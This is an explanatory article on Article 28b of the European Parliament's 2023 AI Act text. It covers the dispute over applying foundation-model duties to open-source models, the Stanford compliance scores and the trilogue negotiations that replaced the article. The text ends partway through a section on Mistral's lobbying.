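# Article 28b of the European Parliament's AI Act text and the 2023 dispute over open-source models

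## What did Article 28b require, and did it cover open-source models?

In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed adding Article 28b, headed "Obligations of the provider of a foundation model", to the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The article would have required providers to test, document and register foundation models before release, including models released under a free and open-source licence. Parliament defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Developers who give their models away protested. Negotiators eventually replaced the article with other rules before the Act was published in July 2024.

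### Models, weights and licences

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical settings, called parameters or weights, that a computer adjusts during training. Large models have billions of them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of data, to suit it to a task or change how it behaves. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, commented on Parliament's text in *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*. It said that research and computing for a new "base" model cost tens of millions of euros, while developers can train small models on desktop hardware.

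A model has open weights if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, whatever the licence allows. A free and open-source licence also lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. In either case, the developer cannot recall the copies or see how people use them. A company that offers its model only through an API, which customers use to send requests to the company's own servers, can withdraw access and see how customers use the model.

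EU law assigns duties by role. A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether paid or free. A downstream provider builds an AI system on a model, whether their own or someone else's. The law firm Sidley pointed out in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) that Article 28b did not cover those who only used foundation models, though other parts of the Act could still apply to them, for instance if their system counted as high-risk.

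### How the Act came to regulate models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a law and sends it to two legislators, the elected Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers. *Artificial intelligence act*, an early briefing on the proposal, notes that the two have equal standing in this procedure. Each adopts its own position, and their negotiators then meet with the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to agree on a single text. Both legislators must approve that text before it becomes law. The articles of an EU law contain its rules. The recitals, numbered paragraphs that come before the articles, give the reasons for the rules and guide their interpretation but are not binding by themselves.

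The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems by their use, regardless of how they were released. It banned a few practices, put strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and called for disclosure in some other cases. Open Future, a European think tank on openness, explained in *How will the AI Act deal with open source AI systems* that a system that could do many things was out of scope unless it could serve as a high-risk system or as part of one.

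The Council moved away from this in its position of 6 December 2022, announced in *General Approach on AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2022). It made "general purpose AI systems" a separate category that included open-source systems. Open-source systems had been covered since at least a French draft of May 2022, which defined the category to include systems put on the market as open-source software, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Council did not apply the high-risk rules to general purpose systems at once. *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, reported that the Commission would first carry out a detailed impact assessment and then adapt the rules through an implementing act, a form of secondary law. Open Future also listed fairly wide exceptions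 for systems made only for research and development, systems that could not serve a high-risk use, providers who had expressly ruled out such uses, and smaller companies.

On paper, an open-source developer could therefore escape the Council's rules by excluding high-risk uses. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the licences of that name, still objected in *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022) that the Council applied many high-risk requirements to all general-purpose services and left many questions open. The employers' federation BusinessEurope warned that the "knock-on effect on open source is unknown".

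OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council settled its position. Parliament was still drafting and could respond. Mondaq's *A new milestone for the regulation of AI systems* attributes Parliament's focus on generative AI to the technology's recent, rapid growth, and Parliament's own summary of its position, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives ChatGPT as the example. Parliament's text regulated foundation models themselves, whatever anyone later built with them. *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, on the legal blog Inside Privacy, called the new duties perhaps the most significant change from the Commission's and Council's drafts.

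### From the April draft to the June vote

The *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, a draft of Article 28b dated 14 April 2023, leaked in the middle of that month. It already contained most of what Parliament adopted two months later, as well as a paragraph that would have been nearly impossible for an open release to comply with.

That paragraph made providers carry out "know your business customer" checks, a practice borrowed from banking, throughout a model's lifetime. They were to take random samples of their downstream providers and find out what those businesses intended to do with the model and what they actually did. They also had to watch for public incidents and notify national authorities of any serious incident or breach of EU law that they identified. Before a downstream provider could use the model at all, the provider of the model had to obtain

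- a name, address, telephone number and email address,
- a copy of an identity document, or an electronic identification,
- the trade register number, if the business had one, and
- a signed commitment to use the model only in ways that comply with EU law.

A company selling access through an API could have had customers identify themselves when they opened an account. A developer who posts weights on a public website could require people to fill in a form before downloading them, but anyone who did so could then pass the file on, which an open-source licence expressly permits. To meet the condition that nobody builds on the model before identifying themselves, the developer would have had to forbid redistribution, and the licence would no longer have been open source. The random checks on actual use would also have been difficult, because the model runs on other people's machines.

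Parliament dropped the whole paragraph. It also loosened the role of outside experts. The April text required a provider to involve independent experts both in managing risks and in evaluating the model. In June, the wording became "appropriate methods such as" the involvement of independent experts, so a provider could justify another method. The reason appears to be in Recital 60h, where members of the European Parliament acknowledged that expertise in assessing such models was lacking and that third-party auditing methods were still under development. The change helped volunteer projects as much as companies, since neither had to find and pay an auditor.

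Other changes both loosened and tightened the draft. The April draft required providers who offered a model as a service to support downstream providers for as long as the service ran, unless they handed over the model with extensive information about its data and development. Parliament moved that clause from the article to Recital 60f, where it was no longer binding. It also added a duty on energy use. For generative models, it replaced the draft's requirement to "document and disclose" the use of copyrighted training data with a requirement to publish a summary of that use.

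The draft's definition of "large training runs" survived almost word for word as Article 3(1e), which covered the production of a powerful AI model using computing resources "above a very high threshold". European Parliament negotiators left the threshold to the AI Office alone, then planned as an independent EU body and later set up inside the Commission. The office was to issue guidelines on the threshold, monitor and record known large runs, and report annually on how foundation models were being developed and used. No duty in Article 28b depended on the size of the run, so a university group and the largest laboratory had the same obligations if their models met the definition of a foundation model. The law finally adopted, by contrast, uses training compute to identify the most capable models.

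Parliament adopted the text as its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. According to the minutes (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023), Dragoş Tudorache, who led work on the text with Brando Benifei, then asked Parliament to send it back to committee so that talks with the Council could begin, and Parliament agreed.

### The adopted article, duty by duty

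The official text of the European Parliament position sets out Article 28b in four paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires a provider to comply before making a foundation model available on the market or putting it into service. This applies whether the model stands alone or is built into a product, and whether the provider offers it as a service or "under free and open source licences".

Paragraph 2 lists seven duties. Under point (a), the provider must show, through design, testing and analysis, that it has identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It must do this before and throughout development, and document any risks it could not remove. Under point (b), the provider may use only training datasets that are subject to appropriate governance, which includes examining whether the sources are suitable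 and whether they carry biases.

Point (c) is the broadest. Throughout its lifecycle, the model must achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability (how far people can understand why it produces an output), corrigibility (how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity. The provider establishes this through extensive testing, documented analysis and methods such as model evaluation. Parliament set no numerical thresholds for these levels. It told providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, including technical standards and official benchmarking guidance, most of which did not yet exist for foundation models.

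Point (d) required providers to use applicable standards to reduce energy use, resource use and waste, but only once those standards were published. It also required models to be able to measure and log their energy and resource consumption. Because this second requirement comes after the sentence delaying the first, it is unclear whether the delay covers both.

Point (e) requires extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that downstream providers can meet their own obligations. Point (f) requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures by which an organisation checks its own compliance, but lets providers experiment with how they set one up. Point (g) requires providers to register the model in an EU database. Under Annex VIII, the entry must cover the data sources, the model's capabilities and limits, the risks left unmitigated and the reason for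 each, the computing power and training time, and the results of benchmarks and of internal and external tests. In a sign of hasty drafting, the annex refers to registration under Article 28b "(e)", its letter in the April draft, though point (e) had since become the documentation duty.

Paragraph 3 requires providers to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the model goes on the market or into service. Volunteer groups often do not last that long, and the paragraph does not address providers that have dissolved.

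Paragraph 4 adds three duties for providers of generative AI, meaning systems intended to produce text, images, audio or video. They must comply with Article 52(1), which requires that people be informed when they are dealing with an AI system. They must train the model with adequate safeguards against generating content that breaks EU law, without prejudice to freedom of expression. And they must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. These duties also apply to anyone who "specialises" a foundation model into a generative system, which includes some people who fine-tune models made by others. Parliament did not settle whether a fine-tuned model also counts as a new foundation model, which would make its maker subject to all of paragraph 2 as well.

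Article 28b's obligations were close in substance to those for high-risk systems, since both included risk management, data governance, documentation, quality management and registration. According to Recital 60g, however, they did not amount to treating foundation models as high-risk systems, and providers did not have to go through the formal conformity assessment that high-risk systems undergo. A breach could bring a fine of up to €10 million or, for a company, 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that was higher. The member states setting the penalties had to take the interests of small companies into account.

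### The contradiction over open source

The opening recitals of the same text, read alone, suggest that open-source developers had little to fear. Recital 12a says that free and open-source software contributes €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU's GDP, and that the Act should not apply to open-source AI components unless a provider places them on the market or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system, a prohibited system or one with transparency duties. Under Recital 12b, developing such components collaboratively or "making them available on open repositories" should not count as placing them on the market. Recital 12c adds that their developers should not have to meet requirements aimed at the AI value chain, particularly towards a provider that uses their component. It encourages them to publish model cards and data cards, short standard descriptions of what a model or dataset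 contains and how well it works.

Article 2(5e) turned the exemption in Recital 12a into a rule, in nearly the same words, but ended with the sentence "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models as defined in Art 3." The European Parliament's official summary of the vote left that sentence out, reporting only that members had added exemptions for research and for AI components under open-source licences.

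If a recital conflicts with an article, the article takes precedence. Articles set the rules and recitals explain them, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from an act's actual provisions. Stability AI made the same distinction when it contrasted the promises in Recitals 12a to 12c with the "binding text", which excluded models from the exemption. Article 28b(1) also explicitly names open-source licences, so two articles support the reading that open-source models were covered.

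The conflict is sharpest over Recital 12c. Under Article 28(2), when someone builds a foundation model directly into a high-risk system, the model's provider must supply documentation, technical access or other assistance to the system's provider. The recital would free open-source developers from this kind of value-chain duty. The texts are compatible if "components" in the recitals means software libraries, tools and narrow models, but not foundation models. That is probably the soundest reading, and under it the recitals don't exempt developers of open foundation models.

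It is not entirely clear whether Article 28b covered noncommercial releases. Volunteers might upload a language model to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and earn nothing from it. Article 28b(1) applies before a provider makes a model "available on the market" or puts it into service. The Commission had defined placing on the market as first making a system available on the EU market, in an article reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a set of government comments on the proposal. Making available meant supply "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free. Parliament changed neither definition. Losing the exemption in Article 2(5e) would only put a foundation model back under the ordinary rules, which are based on commercial supply. On this argument, the volunteers had no obligations under Article 28b, and Recital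 12b supports that conclusion without contradicting any article.

Stability AI was less confident, for two reasons. It read the last sentence of Article 2(5e) as implying that the Act covered open foundation models whether or not anyone had placed them on the market. It also pointed to the other trigger, "putting into service", which meant supplying a system directly to a deployer (a person or body that uses it professionally) for first use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose. That definition contains no commercial test, so a company's download of the volunteers' model might have counted as putting it into service. The first reason is weak, because withdrawing an exemption does not widen a law's scope. The second is stronger, although "intended purpose" is hard to apply to a model designed without a particular purpose, and both definitions refer only to AI systems, not models.

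Even if the volunteers were exempt, it was hard to tell what counted as commercial activity. Recital 12b lists as possible signs a price for the component, paid technical support, a software platform through which the provider earns money from other services, and some uses of personal data. A start-up that gave away its weights and sold support would probably have counted as commercial. The text was unclear about a university laboratory with a corporate sponsor, or a company that published a research model it had no plans to sell. Stability AI asked the legislators to write the principle of Recital 12b into Articles 2 and 3, so that sharing a model freely and openly would count as making it available only if it was done in the course of a commercial activity.

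## Why did open-source developers object, and how strong were their arguments?

Open-source groups began lobbying against Article 28b in April 2023, two months before Parliament adopted it. Eight of them initially wanted Parliament to exempt open foundation models unless someone deployed them commercially or for a regulated use. By July, six of the eight accepted that some of the article's duties were justified but objected to the rest, mainly because volunteers lacked the staff and legal structure to carry them out.

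### The campaign from April to September 2023

The eight groups wrote on 14 April to Benifei, Tudorache and two other members of the European Parliament, Sergey Lagodinsky and Axel Voss. In their letter, which Open Future published as *AI Act open source exemption* (2023), they asked the members to strike the sentence that denied the exemption to open general-purpose models. They did not ask to change the other limits, so the Act would still have applied to open-source systems deployed commercially or put into service for a high-risk, banned or transparency-related use.

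GitHub, where developers store and share code, belongs to Microsoft, which had recently built OpenAI's technology into its search engine. Hugging Face is also a company, and both run sites that depend on people uploading their work. The signatories argued in the letter that the exemption would assure those people that sharing a component did not put it on the market. EleutherAI and LAION would have had to comply themselves. EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers, trains language models for research. LAION, a non-profit based in Hamburg, assembled the collection of captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and trains its own models. The other signatories, Creative Commons, Wikimedia, OpenForum Europe and Open Future, promote open licensing, knowledge or software.

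EleutherAI had released 16 language models, with 154 saved copies of each from different stages of training, so that researchers could study how models learn. The letter's signatories calculated that the group would have to make nearly 2,500 registrations in the EU database if each copy needed its own entry. That was the worst case, because Parliament's text required a provider to "register that foundation model" but did not explain how to count versions. An authority could have accepted 16 entries or even one. The signatories also expected EleutherAI to spend time on conformity assessment, which the adopted text did not require for foundation models.

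LAION published *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* two weeks later, on 28 April. Its supporters included ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories; the German AI Association, which represents more than 400 companies; and 27 individuals, including Robin Rombach, a co-developer of Stable Diffusion. LAION argued that outsiders can audit an open model, that small firms can build on it without depending on a few large suppliers, and that organisations can adapt it without handing over sensitive data. It asked Parliament to exempt open models, where appropriate, from rules meant for closed models offered as a service, and to scale the other rules to actual risk. It also asked for public supercomputers for AI research, which would have directly helped groups like LAION. Finally, LAION warned against treating every foundation model as high-risk, and Parliament later said in Recital 60g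 that its text did not do this.

The campaign's position began to shift in May, after the parliamentary committees voted. In *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), Open Future called the duties "too broad and too vague", but said that the rules on foundation models should cover open ones. It proposed basic duties for all foundation models and further duties for models deployed at scale or commercially. In *Fortune* on 17 July, GitHub's chief legal officer, Shelley McKinley (2023), still thought it unclear how non-profits and academics would comply with "obligations tailored for products".

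Open Future's two-tier idea became the basis of the coalition paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, which six of the April signatories published on 26 July. Wikimedia and OpenForum Europe did not sign it. In its announcement of the paper (2023), Open Future stressed that the coalition was not proposing a "full-fledged exemption" for open-source foundation models.

Stability AI, a commercial developer that released model weights, drafted its own amendments after talks with EU institutions over the summer, and asked for more than the coalition had. LAION also went beyond the July paper, which it had signed and which accepted basic duties on models. Its second letter, *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (21 September 2023), called on the EU to regulate applications of AI and not the underlying technology, which would have meant dropping Article 28b. The board of ELLIS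 supported the letter, as did Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released its LLaMA model comparatively openly.

### The coalition's objections and the adopted wording

The coalition considered the quality management system in point (f) the biggest obstacle. It wrote that such a system typically requires a final product to determine which standards apply, and dedicated staff who know both the law and the technology. The argument about a final product is weak because Parliament described the system's purpose as ensuring and documenting compliance with Article 28b. A provider could therefore have built one around the article's requirements without knowing what people would later make with the model.

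The argument about staff is much stronger. Someone has to write the procedures, check that contributors follow them and keep evidence of the checks. A group whose members come and go may have nobody to do this. Parliament let providers experiment with how they met the duty, and referred in general terms to "proportionate" requirements in Recital 60g. But for high-risk systems it kept an explicit rule, in Article 17(2), that quality management should be proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation, and Article 28b had no such rule. A small group could therefore have cited a binding rule to justify a simpler quality management system if it made high-risk recruitment software, but not if it released a language model.

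The objection about independent experts overstates what the text required. The coalition feared that authorities could read point (a) as requiring outside specialists, whom volunteers could not afford. That reading fitted the April draft, but the adopted text made experts only one option by introducing them with "appropriate methods such as". The coalition added, correctly, that outsiders can examine open models more easily than closed ones. That access would have helped an open developer show that its methods were appropriate.

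On energy, the coalition said that only the owner of the computers could accurately measure and log consumption, and that collaborative projects usually don't own the computers they use. But point (d) required only that the model make such logging possible, not that the developer keep a log. That requirement is odd, and the coalition could have criticised it, because the software and hardware that run a model do the measuring, not the file of weights. Developers can also get energy figures for training from whoever hosts the computers. When Stanford researchers scored EleutherAI on five requirements about data and computing, including energy, it lost one point out of 20.

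Paragraph 3, which required providers to keep documentation for ten years, raised a more serious problem. The coalition asked who would be responsible in a decentralised project with no institution behind it. EleutherAI had itself worked for nearly three years before it became a legal entity. A public repository can easily store the files, but the provider must also keep them at the disposal of national authorities, so somebody has to respond when an authority asks for them. If the group has no legal existence or has dissolved, the authority must either pursue individual volunteers or give up. Parliament could have solved this by letting providers deposit the documentation with a public body.

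Open Future's complaint about vagueness is also valid. It counted six uses of "appropriate" in the committee version of Article 28b, and the adopted version also has six. A large company can ask its lawyers what "appropriate levels" of safety might mean and bear the risk that they are wrong, but a volunteer who could face a fine may sensibly decide not to release the model.

The coalition also objected to Article 2(5d), which exempted research and testing from the Act but excluded tests in real-world conditions. It said this exclusion would impede public demonstrations, which let people without technical skills try a model and find its faults. Demonstrations would have had to meet whatever rules otherwise applied, but the clause did not ban them. Open Future had acknowledged in May that the exclusion addressed civil society groups' fear that companies would run pilot projects on the public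 and call them research.

### Two proposals for narrowing the article

The coalition paper accepted that all foundation models put into service or made available on the market should meet baseline duties. These were points (a), (b) and (e) of paragraph 2, on risks, data and documentation, and all of paragraph 4, on generative AI. The remaining duties, including quality management, registration and the ten-year rule, would apply only to models made available commercially, or put into service and above a threshold that the AI Office would set and periodically review.

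This division does not quite match the coalition's objections. The coalition kept point (a) in the baseline despite its worry about independent experts, which suggests it was worried about how the requirement would be interpreted. It moved point (c), which required testing for safety and cybersecurity, out of the baseline without explaining why volunteers could not do that testing.

The coalition's baseline for "all foundation models" would also have covered only those that somebody supplied commercially or put to use. In a separate recommendation, the coalition asked lawmakers to confirm that publishing a component in an open repository was neither placing it on the market nor putting it into service. Uploading weights would then not have triggered the baseline duties, though another act that counted as putting the model into service still could have.

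Stability AI wanted Article 28b to cover only models intended for use in high-risk systems. Builders of those systems would have had to choose a compliant model. Other models on the market or in service would have been subject only to Article 4a, which required developers to make their "best efforts" to follow general principles such as safety, transparency and fairness. Authorities could infer a developer's intention from its public statements, contracts and financial interests, so a disclaimer alone would not have exempted a model from Article 28b.

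Stability AI also said volunteers were unlikely to have the resources for the technical documentation in point (e) or the copyright summary in paragraph 4. The coalition was willing to accept both requirements, and regarded detailed documentation as necessary for any successful open-source project because new contributors rely on it. Stability AI's argument about fine-tuning was stronger. A person who adapts somebody else's model may never have seen the original training data, and so cannot check it as point (b) requires.

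Stability AI's amended paragraph made no distinction by licence, so it would have benefited closed models as well. A company selling access to a general chatbot could have avoided Article 28b if it did not intend the model for high-risk uses. The coalition's plan was a much smaller change to Parliament's text because it kept commercial models fully covered.

### The Stanford compliance study

The day after Parliament's vote, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, a study of how close existing models came to complying. They identified 22 requirements for foundation model providers and selected 12 that they could assess from public information. They scored ten providers' main models from 0 to 4 on each of the 12, for a maximum of 48. Two researchers independently scored every model, with agreement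 of 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The whole team then settled the scores.

Press reports by Axios, *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023), Tech Brew (2023) and The Decoder give these totals:

| Model | Provider | Release | Score out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Hugging Face and BigScience | Open | 36 |
| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | Open | 29 |
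| PaLM 2 | Google | Closed | 27 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Closed | 25 |
| LLaMA | Meta | Broadly open | 21 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Closed | 7 |
| Luminous | Aleph Alpha | Closed | 5 |

Open models generally did better on disclosing their data and computing resources, while closed models did better on deployment requirements, where PaLM 2 scored 11 out of 12. Axios reported that closed models also led on risk mitigation. Few providers of either kind disclosed the copyright status of their training data, and none explained why it could not mitigate the risks that remained.

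The scores support the coalition's view that open developers could meet the baseline duties on data and documentation. They are weaker evidence for Bommasani and colleagues' conclusion that compliance was feasible overall. To show what was achievable, the researchers took the better of the OpenAI and BLOOM scores on each requirement and got a total of 42. But no single provider had the advantages of both. OpenAI could control access to its model because it kept the weights private, which an open project cannot do. BLOOM had more resources than a typical volunteer project, with more than 1,200 researchers, support from companies and time on a French public supercomputer.

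The study also did not address the coalition's main objection. According to its *Methodology* file, the researchers left out quality management, registration and the "appropriate levels" of point (c) because it made more sense to assess these once the Act was in place. They left out the ten-year rule because foundation models had existed for much less time than that. They acknowledged that their scores therefore underestimated how hard it would be to comply with all 22 requirements.

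### The case for covering open models

An open developer who discovers a dangerous capability after release can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the original weights, so anyone who has a copy can keep using it. Bommasani and colleagues noted that open release also makes it much harder to monitor or influence how people use a model. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one.

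The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wanted the duties to cover open models too. In its *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) supported Article 28b and proposed extending it to all general-purpose systems, "including as open-source software". They warned that such systems could help non-state groups develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheaply. They also wanted to restore customer checks and have providers restrict or withdraw access if they found a risk. They thought this would be manageable because large providers would probably have to check only a select number of customers. They did not explain how a developer who had already published a model's weights could withdraw access.

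LAION's September letter compared open models to Linux, the open-source operating system, whose large community finds and fixes weaknesses quickly. That is a good argument about accidental flaws, which users want repaired. It is less persuasive about deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a model to help with a cyberattack has no reason to install the repair. The coalition paper did not discuss the problem of recalling a released model. It did acknowledge that openness alone was not enough to ensure good outcomes, and it kept the risk assessment in point (a) among the baseline duties.

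The recall argument strongly supports points (a) and (c), which require developers to look for risks and test the model. It gives much less support to the duties that volunteers had the best objections to, which were quality management systems and ten years of record-keeping. The two sides therefore conflicted most directly over point (c).

A second argument was that downstream providers inherit a model's faults. In April 2023, a group led by the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*. The paper argued that biases in a model, or private data it has memorised, carry over into whatever people build on it, and that downstream firms usually lack the access and resources to correct such faults. Irene Solaiman, policy director of Hugging Face, was a co-author, so the company was represented on both sides of the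 debate. The European Parliament used similar reasoning in Recital 60g of the rapporteurs' text, which cited the downstream provider's lack of control over a model's development and the resulting imbalance of power.

The AI Now group was thinking mainly of large companies, and Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) noted that the brief did not treat open source separately. Euronews (2023), reporting an interview with Tudorache, likewise described Parliament's rules as putting obligations on "apex models such as ChatGPT and Bard". Part of the argument is weaker for open models, because a downstream firm can inspect the weights, fine-tune them and sometimes search the training data, but it still can't afford to retrain the model from scratch.

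One of the coalition's examples was Lensa, an app that turned photographs into illustrated portraits and produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, and a reporter was able to trace the behaviour to particular images in LAION's dataset because the dataset was public. The coalition presented this as a success for openness, but it also showed that a fault in open training data could pass through an open model into a commercial product.

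The coalition replied that the EU should treat models as it was planning to treat open-source software, where the manufacturer of a finished product must make sure that the components comply. But the same paper explained that models differ from software because source code is usually enough to understand a program, whereas understanding a model also requires knowledge of its training data and training process. A manufacturer can ensure that an open component complies only if the developer has supplied that information. Creative Commons (2023), a member of the coalition, had said in June that downstream users needed sufficient information about the underlying model.

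The last argument was that large companies would exploit an exemption. AI Now Institute and its co-authors criticised the Council's exception for providers who ruled out high-risk uses. They warned that if developers could escape their duties with a standard disclaimer, well-resourced companies would pass the responsibility to smaller firms. The Ada Lovelace Institute repeated the criticism in October 2023 in *An EU AI Act that works for people and society*. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, argued specifically against a blanket exemption for open source in *AIA Trilogue Topics*.

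The coalition answered that commercial supply would remain covered, so a company could not avoid the rules simply by choosing an open licence. That answer holds for a company that sold a model or charged for support. It is less certain for one that publishes weights for free and profits in other ways, perhaps because outside developers improve its technology or its rivals lose customers. LAION's September letter recommended that organisations publish base models and keep fine-tuned versions proprietary. Under the coalition's plan, such a company's duties would have depended on whether the free release counted as commercial activity, which Parliament's text left unclear.

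Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had opposed exempting general-purpose AI because of the loophole, but also worried that some proposals would discourage open releases. It later suggested that small companies and research non-profits releasing advanced open models should be able to apply for a waiver from certain duties. Because eligibility depended on who the developer was, large companies would have stayed within the rules whatever licence they chose. But volunteers would have had to apply and wait for an authority's decision before they knew which rules they had to follow.

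## How did the negotiations of autumn 2023 replace Article 28b?

Negotiators held the first trilogue on 14 June 2023, straight after Parliament's vote, and reached a political agreement on 8 December. They replaced Article 28b with light duties for providers of all general-purpose AI models, heavier duties for the most capable models, and a partial exemption for open-source ones. Open-source groups had asked for some of these changes, but the most visible pressure came from company executives and the governments of France, Germany and Italy, who raised concerns about competitiveness and did not mention open source.

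### The executives' letter

More than 150 business leaders signed an open letter against Parliament's text on 30 June, according to *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’* (Shin, 2023). They included the heads of Renault and Siemens and all three founders of Mistral AI, a new French company that builds language models. In the letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, they objected that Parliament would heavily regulate foundation models regardless of their use. They predicted that compliance costs and liability risks would drive companies and investors out of Europe. They wanted the law to state only broad principles and leave an expert EU regulator to work out the details and adapt them as risks became clearer.

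The executives did accept some duties, writing that safety testing before release, labels on AI-generated content and a duty of care in development "must be enforced". Article 28b required similar testing, so the dispute was largely about how much detail legislators should write into the law.

Some signatories also supported the open-source campaign. Yann LeCun of Meta signed in June and backed LAION's letter in September. The chief executive and the chairman of the German AI Association signed too, and their association had supported LAION's letter in April. But the changes the executives asked for would have helped closed developers as much as open ones.

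### The presidency's tiers

Spain chaired the Council from July to December, and its officials had to negotiate for the member states and reconcile the Council's rules on general purpose systems with Parliament's rules on foundation models. At the third trilogue, on 2 and 3 October, the Commission orally suggested a "two-tier compromise solution", according to a press report quoted in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). Providers of all foundation models would follow good practices such as documentation and testing. Those whose models had a "significant impact" might also face evaluations or outside audits. A source suggested that size could separate the two groups.

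On 17 October the presidency sent member states a set of "landing zones", outlines of a possible deal without legal wording, with its note *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the EU, 2023). The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) and a lobbying paper, Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), both describe the plan. It had three tiers:

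- transparency requirements for all foundation models,
- additional requirements for "very capable foundation models", and
- specific requirements for "general purpose AI systems at scale".

The possible criteria included training compute, the amount of training data and the number of users. Google argued that compute was a poor measure of risk because better algorithms can achieve the same performance with fewer operations, and because one model may have had careful safety testing while another trained with equal compute had none. Google preferred performance benchmarks, though it conceded that suitable ones were not yet well established. Google was right that compute does not measure risk directly, but a developer can calculate compute before training ends, while benchmarks require a model to test.

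Google pointed out that a provider may not know how to count users when other firms build the model into many products. Counting would have been even harder for open models, which anyone can copy.

Parliament's negotiators appeared to accept the tiers at the fourth trilogue on 24 October. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) says Parliament thereby abandoned its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models, and that the stricter duties would mainly have affected leading providers, most of them outside Europe. The presidency presented a draft on 5 November. Two days later, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), it proposed giving the Commission exclusive powers to investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models. Providers of "high-impact" models would have had to use adversarial evaluations, in which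 testers try to make a model misbehave. Euractiv reported that Parliament's lead negotiators suggested their own criteria for identifying the most powerful models.

Point (c) of Parliament's Article 28b required testing from every provider, and this was the duty the coalition and its critics most clearly disagreed about. The presidency now wanted to require the most demanding tests only for the most capable models, whether open or closed.

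### The breakdown in November

The presidency lacked the member states' support. Opposition emerged at a Council meeting on 9 November, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting the next day because the presidency had no clear mandate. Kai Zenner, adviser to the German member Axel Voss, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that he would have put the Act's chances that day at 10 per cent at most. By the following Wednesday he thought they were about even, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

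On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in an informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (Italy, France and Germany, 2023). They argued that the risks lie in how AI systems are applied, so the Act should regulate applications rather than "the technology as such". They rejected a two-tier approach to foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

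Each developer would have to publish a model card with details such as the model's number of parameters, intended use and limits, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's weaknesses). An AI governance body could check how developers applied the cards and would make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them after an observation period and an impact assessment, but only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements without correcting the problem.

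Volunteer developers could have met a model-card requirement more easily than the baseline duties the coalition had accepted in July, since many open developers already published such cards. But OpenAI and Google would have had the same light duties.

Voss replied that Parliament could not accept the proposal. He wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which was what Parliament was asking for. Mozilla argued that smaller firms using a model might be unable to fix flaws built into it, much as the AI Now group had argued in April. That is a good answer to the claim that risks lie only in applications. The three governments had partly conceded this point, because bias studies and red-teaming can reveal faults in a model before anyone builds an application on it.

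Researchers, think tanks and civil society groups also supported the Spanish presidency's binding approach in a letter, described in Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*. Bareis criticised self-regulation in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* and pointed to a letter that experts sent to the German government on 28 November. On 1 December, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models proposed binding disclosure duties to break the deadlock (Stanford CRFM, 2023).

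### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

Mistral's opposition is well documented. Its founders signed the June letter, and so did Cédric O, listed only as France's former secretary of state for digital affairs. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, described O as a co-founder of Mistral who led its lobbying and was a close ally of President Macron. Stanford CRFM noted that Mistral had "loudly raised concerns" about the burden of compliance. According to IAPP, the French and German governments argued that home-grown companies such as Mistral would suffer.

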